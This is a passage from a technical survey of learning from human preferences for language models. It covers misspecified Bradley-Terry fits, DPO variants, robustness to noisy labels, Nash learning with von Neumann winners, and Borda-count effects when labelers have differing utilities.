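Agnostic learning handles the first problem because it requires the learner only to do nearly as well as the best model in its class. This is close to learning from labels that an adversary has altered. In the three-response example from the start, the Bradley-Terry model predicted that people would choose x over z 90.3% of the time, but the true rate was 80%. The data look as if the model were true and someone had reversed about 10 of every 100 comparisons of x with z. An algorithm that tolerates any 10 reversals also tolerates the model's error here. Protection against random mistakes isn't enough, because the reversals all fall on one pair and go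 in one direction.

However, the true choice rate is 80% if the model is wrong and 90.3% if the labels are corrupted. The dataset is the same in both cases, so the developer has to decide which explanation to believe.

### What a false Bradley-Terry model converges to

The closest Bradley-Terry fit depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and this can determine which response ranks first. Suppose people choose x over y 60% of the time, x over z 60%, and y over z 90%, so a majority chooses x over each alternative. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the fit still ranks y first, because y's large win over z raises its score, and predicts that people choose x over y only 46% of the time. If the dataset contains ten times as many comparisons of x with y as of each other pair, the prediction rises to 58% and x ranks first.

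More data with the same mix of pairs wouldn't change either result. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a similar three-option example in which the fit ranks another option above the best one. It also proves that, when choice rates are near 50%, the fitted scores are a weighted least-squares approximation to the log-odds of the choices, which discards any cyclic pattern.

A developer can remove the dependence on sampling by giving every pair the same weight, as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) does. In the example, the scores then stay the same whichever pairs are most common in the dataset, but y still ranks first, with 0.60 against 0.27 for x.

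A good fit doesn't prove that the scores measure utility either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if, for each prompt, the winners and losers come independently from two separate distributions. A developer can create such a dataset by pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's and always labelling the strong model's answer the winner. The fitted score then measures how much more common a response is among the winners than among the losers, so the reward model may have learned only to distinguish the two models' answers.

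### When the policy is too limited

DPO can fit a wrong model even if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, because its derivation assumes that the policy can produce any probability distribution over responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that a neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so many reward functions don't match any policy it can represent.

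Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 1. DPO treats λ·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the policy's implied reward. With λ = 1, the implied rewards are θ, −θ and 0, apart from a shared constant, and no value of θ makes them match the true rewards.

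The dataset contains 5 comparisons of the first response with the second, 5 of the second with the third, and 50 of the first with the third. People choose the first response over the third 73% of the time, and those 50 comparisons alone would set θ to 1. The other 10 alone would set θ below zero because the second response usually wins them. The best fit to all 60 comparisons is θ = 0.40.

| Training | θ | Probabilities of the three responses | Average reward |
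|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, counts of 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO, counts of 10, 10 and 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO (the proposed repair) | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |

With the unbalanced counts, training makes the best response the least likely one and lowers the average reward. Balanced counts prevent this. DPO meets the agnostic standard in both cases, since no other θ fits the comparisons better. But the standard concerns only fit, so a policy can meet it and still be worse than the untrained one.

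RLHF with a separate reward model avoids this problem. The reward model can learn the true rewards, and the second stage then looks for the policy with the highest average reward. That stage can always keep the starting policy, θ = 0, so the average reward never ends up lower than it began. This advantage disappears if the reward model's own class is too limited.

Gopalan and colleagues' method, AuxDPO, repairs DPO by adding an adjustable offset to the implied reward of every response in the training data. The offsets let training fit the comparisons without moving the policy in the wrong direction. Unrestricted offsets could fit every comparison and leave the policy unchanged, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that wouldn't change the best policy if added to the true reward. In the example, the first two responses must therefore have the same offset. Setting θ = −0.5 and the offsets to 1.5,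 1.5 and 0 gives rewards of exactly 1, 2 and 0. These rewards fit every comparison perfectly, so the counts no longer matter.

The theory assumes that a strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. But with λ = 1, ordinary RLHF's target policy is at about θ = −1.0, with an average reward of 1.42. The repair therefore moves the policy in the right direction, but only about half as far as it should.

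In a test on multiple-choice questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.4% correctly before preference training. After training on a general preference dataset, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from the same benchmark as the test questions, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when training could change only a small part of the network, where the theory predicts the most trouble for DPO. However, AuxDPO's offsets can also absorb mislabelled comparisons, so the gains may not all come from correcting for the limited policy class. AuxDPO used nearly three times as much memory as DPO on most of the graphics processors.

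### Bounds that allow for a wrong model

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove guarantees that don't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. They measure a scoring function h by its ranking error E(h), the share of comparisons in which h scores the rejected response higher. Training minimises the logistic loss L(h) instead, because ranking error is too hard to minimise directly. If every function in the class separates the scores of any two responses by at least a margin γ, then

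E(h) − E* + G_E ≤ (L(h) − L* + G_L) / (βγ)

- E(h) − E* is the amount by which h's ranking error exceeds the lowest in the class. An agnostic guarantee limits this quantity.
- L(h) − L* is the same excess for the logistic loss. Better training and more data can reduce it to zero.
- G_E is the ranking error that the learner could save, relative to E*, by picking a different function from the class for each pair.
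- G_L is the same saving for the logistic loss. It is zero if the Bradley-Terry model is true and the class contains the true reward.
- Dividing by βγ converts a shortfall in loss into a limit on ranking error.

In the earlier example, the rates were 60%, 60% and 90%, with equal numbers of each pair. G_E is zero because the order (x, y, z) agrees with the majority on all three pairs. G_L is 0.048 because no scores can reproduce all three rates. With β = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound therefore allows an excess ranking error of up to 0.48 even after perfect training. The actual excess is 0.067, because the fit puts x and y in the wrong order.

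The margin is necessary. Suppose people always choose the same one of two near-synonymous responses, but no function in the class can separate their scores by more than 0.01. A function that scores them equally has a loss of 0.693, and the best function has a loss of 0.688. If a tie counts as an error, the first function has a ranking error of 1 and the second has a ranking error of 0. An excess loss of only 0.005 can therefore accompany the largest possible excess error, and Mohri and Zhong prove that without the margin, no bound of this type can guarantee anything.

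Ordinary neural networks don't satisfy the margin condition. If a network's scores vary smoothly with the prompt, it can't switch from favouring one response to favouring another without passing through a tie. Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin in the loss. They subtract γ from the score gap before calculating the loss, so training penalises even a correct order if the gap is too small. The resulting bound holds for any class, but it has an extra term:

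E(h) − E* + G_E ≤ (L_γ(h) − L_γ* + G_γ) / ln(1 + e^(βγ)) + A

L_γ is the loss with the margin and G_γ is its gap. The term A measures how much the margin raises the loss of even the best functions in the class. It vanishes if the class can rank every comparison correctly with arbitrarily large score gaps. But no function can rank every comparison correctly if people sometimes choose differently between the same two responses. For a pair with a 70% choice rate, β = 1 and γ = 1, A is 0.54. Misordering this pair adds only 0.40 to the ranking error, so the bound is useless there. With a 95% choice rate, A is 0.18 and misordering adds 0.90, so the bound provides some protection.

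The analysis also led to a method, SA-DPO, which uses a smaller margin for responses with similar meanings. On the 20% of test pairs with the most similar responses, it ranked 70% correctly, compared with 59% for DPO and 65% for a method with a fixed margin. An automated judge preferred its answers to DPO's 58.5% of the time. These gains are useful, but neither a low ranking error nor a high win rate rules out a large loss of utility.

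### Labels flipped at a known rate

The simplest model of bad labels assumes that each one has the same probability ε of being reversed. If the developer knows ε, training can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected DPO loss for a comparison:

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(chosen, rejected) − ε · ℓ(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss, with the preferred response first. On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. If people choose x over y 70% of the time and 10% of labels flip, the recorded rate is 66%, and the correction recovers (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80 = 70%.

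The correction amplifies random variation. With a flip rate of ε = 0.4, it multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 3 and subtracts twice the loss for the opposite label. The correction also depends on knowing ε. A recorded rate of 66% fits both a 70% preference with 10% of labels flipped and a 76.7% preference with 20% flipped.

Uniform label flips do limited harm because they act like a change in the link function and don't alter which response wins more often. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that DPO still learns the right relative weights on the responses' features if those features are normally distributed and the flips are unrelated to them. In that case, robust methods can improve only the overall scale of the scores and the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

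Real labeling errors probably don't occur at a uniform rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports estimates from 1.4% to 47.8% for public datasets. At 47.8%, the labels would be almost worthless, so the highest estimates may partly reflect real differences in preference. The same paper argues that mistakes are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore gives each example its own flip rate.

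Correcting for flipped labels with a single overall flip rate helps only partly, even when the flips are random. *CompassDPO* (2026) compared several methods on a safety dataset after flipping up to 30% of its labels. Performance fell more slowly with corrections that used one overall rate, but the drop was still noticeable at the higher flip rates.

### An adversary with a budget

A more cautious approach allows errors of any pattern but limits their total size. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that repeatedly offers a person two options. A known link function converts the difference in utility between the options into the probability of choosing each one, but an error shifts that difference. People learn from experience, so the error in round t is at most C·t^(a−1), where C is a constant and a lies between 0 and 1. With C = 1 and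 a = 0.5, for example, the limit is 0.1 in round 100 and 0.01 in round 10,000.

Regret here is cumulative. It adds up, over T rounds, how far the best option's win rate against the offered options exceeds one half. Cheng and colleagues prove that in the worst case it grows at least in proportion to

d · max(√T, T^a)

where d is the number of dimensions that describe an option. The √T part comes from ordinary randomness in people's choices, so errors with a ≤ 0.5 don't make the bound any worse. With a = 0.75 and 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and T^a is 1,000, so the errors dominate. The learner can't avoid this even if it knows a. Average regret per round can still approach zero as long as a is below 1. If a equals 1, the errors never shrink and the average may not either. An algorithm from the same paper matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when a is known.

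Several sources of feedback can average out random variation but not a bias that they share. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* studies a learner that gets one label from each of M sources in each of K episodes. Each source's choice probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of ω over all episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is

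max(√(K/M), ω)

Suppose K is 10,000 and ω is 50, an average error of half a percentage point per episode. With one source, the randomness term is 100. With four sources it falls to 50, and adding more sources doesn't lower the bound further.

The paper's algorithm achieves a regret of √(K/M) + ω by giving less weight to comparisons it is still uncertain about, since a small bias there can distort the estimate most. A learner that pools the labels and treats them as unbiased can have a regret of about ω√K. In the example, that is 5,000, compared with about 50 to 150 for the paper's algorithm.

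### Hedging against nearby choice rates

A developer can also protect against every choice rate close to the observed one. The ambiguity set then contains choice probabilities instead of rewards. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a version of DPO that works this way, called DPO-PRO. If q is the observed rate for a pair, the method allows any rate p with

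(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q)

where ρ sets the size of the set. This is a limit on the chi-squared divergence between the two rates. The worst rate is always at the edge of the set, on the side that contradicts the model's current preference. Unless that edge lies beyond 0 or 1, the loss for the pair becomes

DPO loss + √(ρ · q(1 − q)) · |m|

where m is the gap between the two responses' implied rewards. The added penalty discourages large gaps, especially when people are divided. Here is its effect on a single pair with ρ = 0.1:

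| Observed choice rate | Gap under DPO | Gap under DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.00 |

With this ρ, the model becomes indifferent whenever the observed rate is between about 35% and 65%. The penalty is zero when q is 0 or 1, so DPO-PRO is the same as DPO if each pair has a single label, as in most preference datasets. The developer can replace the labels with rates such as 0.95 and 0.05, but every pair then has the same penalty weight.

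Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on general instructions and on a public health task in which a language model writes reward functions for allocating service calls. They compared it with DPO and DrDPO, an earlier method that hedges against changes in the whole dataset. The table shows how often each trained model's output beat the preferred response in the dataset. The ranges cover three values of ρ.

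| Task and judge | Flip rate | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, reward model | 0 | 29.8% | 29.4% | 27.2–32.6% |
| General, reward model | 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.0–27.8% |
| General, reward model | 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0–24.1% |
| General, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 43.8% | 44.9% | 40.3–43.2% |
| General, GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 36.2% | 38.8% | 33.3–35.2% |
| General, GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 27.0% | 25.5% | 28.0–29.0% |
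| Public health, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| Public health, GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

On general instructions, DPO-PRO was consistently ahead only at a flip rate of 60%. That rate reverses most preferences (a true preference rate of 90% becomes 42%), so a method that learns less from the labels will do less damage, and the result doesn't show that DPO-PRO can recover the right preferences.

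The public health result at 30% is more encouraging, because most of those labels are still correct. However, both robust methods did much better with corrupted labels than with clean ones, which suggests that the test is noisy. DPO-PRO also trailed DPO by almost 20 points when the labels were clean, so a developer who overestimates the noise could lose a lot of performance by using DPO-PRO.

### Errors that people share

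All these methods work only if mistakes are random, limited in size, or different from one source to another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common mistakes that may not meet any of these conditions: people tend to find longer answers more helpful, and they sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one.

Suppose people choose a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy correct one 80% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit with β = 1 scores the wrong answer 1.39 higher. People who really valued fluency that much would produce the same data, so no statistical test on the comparisons can detect the error. More labelers would only make the 80% estimate more precise. DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 would shrink the gap to 0.72 but still favour the wrong answer.

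Some systematic errors can be detected because people contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets, and the inconsistencies tended in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's judgement about harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But this filter can't identify people who make the same mistake every time, and it may increase their influence by removing others.

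Finding such mistakes requires information from outside the comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fact-checking and expert labels to catch errors in fluent answers, and evaluations that control for length. An expert can establish that an answer about burns is wrong, but it is much harder to rule out that someone who always chooses the longer answer simply likes long answers.

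## Learning from preferences without assuming a utility

Most of the methods described so far assume that a utility exists, even if the learner can't identify it. A learner can also drop this assumption and look for a policy that wins its comparisons with other policies. This approach still works when preferences run in a cycle, which no utility can represent.

### Cyclic preferences

Suppose 100 people compare three answers. Thirty rank them A > B > C, twenty rank them B > C > A, and forty rank them C > A > B. The other ten choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, perhaps because a different feature matters most to them in each comparison. In total, 80 people choose A over B, 60 choose B over C, and 70 choose C over A.

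If people usually choose the answer with the higher utility, these rates require u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Every increasing and symmetric link function implies the same three inequalities, so leaving the link unknown doesn't remove the contradiction.

The majority choices of the first ninety people would form a cycle even without the last ten, although each of the ninety has a consistent ranking. The exact rates also show that some individuals must choose in a cycle. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majority choices, so if everyone had one, the three rates would add up to at most 200%. They add up to 210%, so at least ten people must choose in a cycle, as the last ten do.

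Researchers have long debated whether real individuals have cyclic preferences (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*). For groups, *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence that in practice, often no single option beats all the others.

### The von Neumann winner

Any single answer in the example loses to another one, but a mixture can avoid losing. A von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over options that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every alternative. To find it, define the margin of one option over another as its win rate minus its loss rate. The margins are 0.6 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C, and 0.4 for C over A. If w(A), w(B) and w(C) are the probabilities in the mixture, it ties with A and with B when

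0.4 · w(C) = 0.6 · w(B)

0.6 · w(A) = 0.2 · w(C)

The mixture must therefore choose C three times as often as A and one and a half times as often as B, which gives probabilities of 1/6 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/2 for C. Against A, it wins 1/6 · 50% + 1/3 · 20% + 1/2 · 70% = 50% of the time. It also wins half the time against B and against C.

Such a mixture always exists. Consider a game in which the learner and an opponent each choose a distribution over the same options, and the learner's payoff is its average margin. The game is zero-sum, because whatever one player gains the other loses. If players had to choose a single option, the one who moved second could always win in our example. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that the order doesn't matter once both players can randomise:

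max over w [ min over v of margin(w, v) ] = min over v [ max over w of margin(w, v) ]

The game is also symmetric, so the opponent can guarantee any margin that the learner can by using the same mixture. They can't both guarantee a positive margin, so the value of the game is zero, and the learner has a mixture that no opponent can beat. If one option beats every other, it is the only von Neumann winner.

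This is the maximin rule again, but the worst case is over rival options instead of rival utilities. It doesn't need a baseline or a unit of utility, because win rates already have a common scale.

A simpler rule is to choose the Borda winner, the option with the highest average win rate against the others. If every pair is equally common in the data, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options in the same order. In the example, A and C tie for first with 55% each. But adding a second copy of B puts A ahead, because A now has two easy wins, and adding a copy of A instead puts C ahead. With the von Neumann winner, adding a copy only divides the original option's probability between the copies. Dudík and colleagues consider this property crucial, because a large class of policies may contain many that behave identically.

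The von Neumann winner also doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, if the learner knows the win rates. In the earlier example with rates of 60%, 60% and 90%, x beats both alternatives, so x is always the von Neumann winner. Under the Bradley-Terry fit, the top response depended on the mix of pairs.

### From elections to language models

The idea comes from voting theory. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) cites work on it from 1965 to 1984 under the name "minimax winner". Dudík and colleagues brought it to dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. For example, a search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods and observe which method's results people click.

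They also added context, such as the search query. The options are then policies, and the margin between two policies is their average margin over all contexts. The von Neumann winner becomes a distribution over the policies in a given class.

Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models and called it Nash learning from human feedback. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.) They replaced the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes two responses and predicts how often people choose the first. This network can represent cyclic preferences because it doesn't have to give each response a single score.

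In one example, three groups of people choose between three answers, and each group is indifferent except between one pair. The first group always chooses the second answer over the first, the second group the first over the third, and the third group the third over the second. Suppose the first group makes up 30.3% of the population and the others 34.8% each. A Bradley-Terry fit then ranks the first answer slightly ahead, so a policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives that answer. If the first group were slightly larger than the others, the policy would always give the second answer. The von Neumann winner gives the three answers with probabilities 0.348, 0.348 and 0.303, and small changes in the group sizes change these probabilities only slightly.

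Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture better reflects the diversity of preferences. But the contrast is smaller in ordinary RLHF, because with a KL penalty such a small difference in reward would hardly change the policy.

### A training loop

Language models have too many possible responses for a developer to solve the game directly, so training approaches the solution in small steps. Munos and colleagues also subtract λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy from each player's payoff. Each round of their algorithm, Nash-MD, works as follows:

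1. Build an opponent by mixing the current policy π with the reference policy: opp(y) = π(y)^(1−ηλ) · π_ref(y)^(ηλ) / Z, where η is the step size and Z makes the probabilities sum to one.
2. Sample responses and use the preference model to estimate P(y over opp), the rate at which each response beats the opponent's responses.
3. Update the policy to π_new(y) = opp(y) · exp(η · P(y over opp)) / Z′, where Z′ is another normalising constant.
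4. Repeat with the new policy.

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, with λ = 0.1 and η = 1. In the first round, A and C each win 53.3% of comparisons and B wins 43.3%, so the policy shifts to 34.4% A, 31.1% B and 34.4% C. With less B to beat, A's win rate falls to 52.5% in the second round, while C's rises to 53.7% and C becomes the most common output. If the steps shrink at the right rate, the policy approaches an equilibrium of about 28% A, 24% B and 48% C.

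As in ordinary RLHF, the KL term keeps the policy in the region where the learned model is likely to be accurate. It also gives the game a single equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best.

Mixing the reference policy into the opponent, as Nash-MD does, also makes the latest version of the policy converge. In ordinary self-play, where a policy trains against itself, the policy can circle around the equilibrium, so that only the average of all its past versions converges. Using that average for a language model means storing and sampling from many past versions, which takes a lot of storage and compute.

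However, the penalised equilibrium is no longer a von Neumann winner. In the example, a policy that always gives C beats it 53% of the time. The guarantee becomes

win rate ≥ 1/2 − λ · (KL of the rival − KL of the policy)

where both KL divergences are from the reference policy. The guarantee is therefore weaker against rivals that are far from the reference. A smaller λ tightens it but can slow training down. After T rounds, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)). Getting this bound down to 0.1 takes about 80 rounds with λ = 1 and about 8,000 with λ = 0.1.

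Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that another self-play algorithm can reach the original, unpenalised equilibrium. After an initial phase, its error shrinks by a constant factor per round. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every option nonzero probability. The (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) mixture meets this condition, but a language model's equilibrium probably doesn't, because most possible responses are nonsense.

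### Experiments with language models

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising posts, with a large language model as the judge. A model trained only to beat the reference policy did so 94% of the time, but it lost 84% of its comparisons with a Nash-MD model. A model that reliably beats one fixed opponent can therefore still lose often to others. The same Nash-MD model beat an RLHF model 60% of the time. They caution that this result does not prove Nash learning is better, because the two methods relied on different learned models and the experiment was small.

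Later methods train on the policy's own responses without Nash-MD's mixed opponent. SPPO updates the policy according to measured win rates, while INPO trains it on pairs of responses without estimating win rates. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that INPO can fail because it learns only about responses that its policy already tends to produce. If the best response is extremely rare under the reference policy, INPO may never find it. In the paper's example, the number of samples required grows exponentially with 1/λ. When λ = 0.01, INPO has at least a 95% chance of making no real progress after 900 million samples.

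ENPO adds a second policy that looks for opponents against which the current policy is poorly tested, and a training term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. It avoids the exponential growth, but the version with a guarantee still needs about a million comparisons in its hundredth round alone. A less demanding version, DENPO, replaces the search with an approximation.

Nan and colleagues compared DENPO with INPO and with XPO, an exploratory version of DPO that assumes the Bradley-Terry model. They used each method to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. The table shows averages over three runs, with win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard and scores for MT-Bench. The bold settings use steps eight times as large as the default and a KL penalty a quarter as strong.

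| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 28.6% | 36.4% | 6.64 |
| XPO | 40.8% | 45.3% | 6.91 |
| INPO, default | 45.8% | 50.8% | 6.99 |
| INPO, bold | 26.8% | 17.7% | 5.38 |
| DENPO, default | 44.3% | 50.7% | 6.93 |
| DENPO, bold | 47.9% | 55.1% | 7.04 |

INPO was slightly ahead of DENPO with the default settings, but DENPO kept working with aggressive settings that left INPO worse than the original model. The best DENPO setting beat the best INPO setting by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 points on Arena-Hard. The exact size of this lead is uncertain because each setting was run only three times.

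The experiment doesn't test whether Nash learning handles cycles better. The training preferences came from a reward model that gives each response a single score, so they couldn't be cyclic. Apart from the KL term, the von Neumann winner for each prompt was the response with the highest score. The methods' results must therefore differ because of how they searched for good responses and updated the policy. A more direct test would use human comparisons with measured cycles.

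### Guarantees when the model class is wrong

A von Neumann winner exists whatever people's preferences are, but a learner has to find it from limited data. Dudík and colleagues prove an agnostic guarantee on the learner's regret, which is the amount by which the best single policy in a given class would have beaten the options the learner offered, added up over all rounds.

Their first algorithm runs two copies of a standard bandit algorithm against each other. Each round, both copies receive the context and pick an option. The copy whose option wins gets a reward of +1 and the other gets −1. With K options, N policies and T rounds, regret grows at most in proportion to √(KT ln N), even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences.

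The number of policies enters only through its logarithm, but the algorithm has to keep a separate weight for every policy. A class defined by 100 yes-or-no settings contains about 10³⁰ policies, far too many to store.

Two other algorithms from the same paper avoid this by using an optimisation oracle, a routine that finds the policy in the class with the lowest total cost on a list of examples. Ordinary classification software can serve as the oracle. The learner first compares random pairs of options, then uses the oracle to compute an approximate von Neumann winner, and plays it for the remaining rounds. But the regret bound grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. With 10 options, 10³⁰ policies and a million rounds, the bounds are about 190,000 for these algorithms and 26,000 for the impractical one, ignoring constants.

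*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm with √T regret, assuming that the learner's class of comparison models contains the true one. These models predict a win rate for every pair of options, so they allow cyclic preferences and don't require a utility. For each context, the algorithm uses the predicted win rates to find a mixture of options that no single option is predicted to beat by much. The mixture also gives every option enough probability to detect prediction errors. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) extends efficient learning with √T regret to continuous ranges of options.

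Saha and Krishnamurthy found that, without that assumption, it is hard to adapt the efficient √T algorithms for ordinary bandits, which rely on accurate estimates of every policy's regret. Suppose x always beats y, x ties with z, and y beats z by a tiny margin. The learner must compare y with z to measure how far z falls short, but y is a terrible option, so each use of it adds to the learner's regret.

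In a million rounds, for example, the learner might need to distinguish a 50.05% win rate for y over z from a 50.4% one, which takes about 220,000 comparisons at 95% reliability. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The usual proof therefore doesn't carry over, though an efficient algorithm may still exist, since a learner could play x without ever measuring z's shortfall.

Progress on ordinary bandits may offer another route. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses an optimisation oracle and achieves √T regret, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier oracle-based methods for this problem achieved T^(2/3) regret, including one published two months before in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026).

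The theorem doesn't show whether the natural approach of running two copies of the new algorithm against each other would solve the dueling problem. It assumes that an adversary fixes all the losses before play begins, but each copy would face an opponent that reacts to its earlier choices. The theorem also requires extra samples of contexts, which a developer with a large collection of prompts could easily supply.

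The guarantee for ENPO assumes that the policy class contains the target of nearly every update, so it isn't agnostic either. A class of neural networks may not satisfy this assumption.

### What winning half the comparisons is worth

A policy can be a von Neumann winner and still serve people badly, because every win counts equally, however much or little better the preferred response is. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a model with better style wins two of three comparisons against a model that corrects a dangerous medical error. If these are the only two policies, the stylish model is the von Neumann winner. How much average utility Nash learning can guarantee depends on further assumptions about how people choose.

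When preferences are cyclic, the solution is a lottery, and its guarantee holds only before the draw. Once the policy in the first example draws C, 60% of people would rather have had B. Saha and Krishnamurthy show that if regret is calculated from the options drawn instead of their probabilities, no learner can keep it low in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

The lottery also uses the same probabilities for every user. In the example with three groups, people in the first group get the first answer about a third of the time, although they always choose the second answer over it. A policy that could ask users what they want, or infer it from the prompt, would serve all three groups better than any fixed mixture.

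The guarantee also depends on the set of rivals. If the developer removes A from the first example, the winner changes from a mixture to always giving B. Removing B makes C the winner, and removing C makes A the winner. Even a class of policies that all give dangerous advice about burns has a von Neumann winner. Pessimistic methods such as P3O deliberately restrict the rivals to those that the data cover.

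Defenders can reply that the guarantee goes no further than the data support. Dudík and colleagues start from the premise that comparisons provide "no measure of the absolute quality of actions". A method that reports utilities has to get the missing information from an assumed link function, and Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that no other method can reliably find the most preferred policy from win-loss labels alone. A claim about win rates is also easy to check by proposing a rival policy, collecting new comparisons and counting the wins.

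This defends the claim well, but it doesn't show that the policy is a good choice. If one mistake on a medical question matters more than a hundred small improvements in style, the developer needs some measure of importance, such as the stated amounts of money that Whitfill and Slocum collected, because more comparisons would only make the win rates more precise.

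## One policy for people with different utilities

Developers usually train one policy for everyone, using comparisons from many people whose utilities differ. This policy can't match each person's utility, but it might do well on average, or at least avoid failing any group badly. How strong a guarantee is possible depends on how people's choices relate to their utilities and on what the learner knows about who made each choice.

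### Hidden context and the Borda count

Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as a labeler's age or politics, or whether they wanted a quick or a thorough answer. Even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the pooled choices of people with different utilities generally don't, so a reward model fitted to those choices is a compromise between the utilities.

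This compromise follows the Borda count, the share of its comparisons that a response wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for a reward model that can assign any score to any response. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same pool. If r is the best fit, then for every response y

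average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = share of comparisons that y wins

where σ is the logistic function and z is a random response from the pool. If the two sides differed, changing r(y) alone would improve the fit. The left side rises with r(y), so a response that wins a larger share must have a higher score.

The Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable over responses that some people love and others dislike. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths:

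| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |

With β = 1, people choose the medium summary over each of the others 50.3% of the time, so the reward model ranks it first even though its average utility is the lowest. Its reward is only 0.013 higher than the others', so the policy would hardly change under a strong KL penalty, but hard optimisation would make the policy give medium summaries almost every time.

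Shirali and colleagues found the same effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", as the options and estimated each answer's utility for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility, but the Borda count put the third answer first, although it was the second or third choice of each group. Moving 20% of the probability in the pool of alternatives was enough to change the Borda winner.

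If everyone prefers one response to another, the Borda count does at least rank the preferred one higher. A real reward model may not, because it can't score each response independently of the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and others for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. In some populations, the best-fitting weights rank a response below one that everyone likes less, because the weights that order this pair correctly fit the other comparisons worse.

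### What one comparison per person leaves out

If each person makes only one comparison, neither the Borda count nor any other rule can reliably find the response with the highest average utility.

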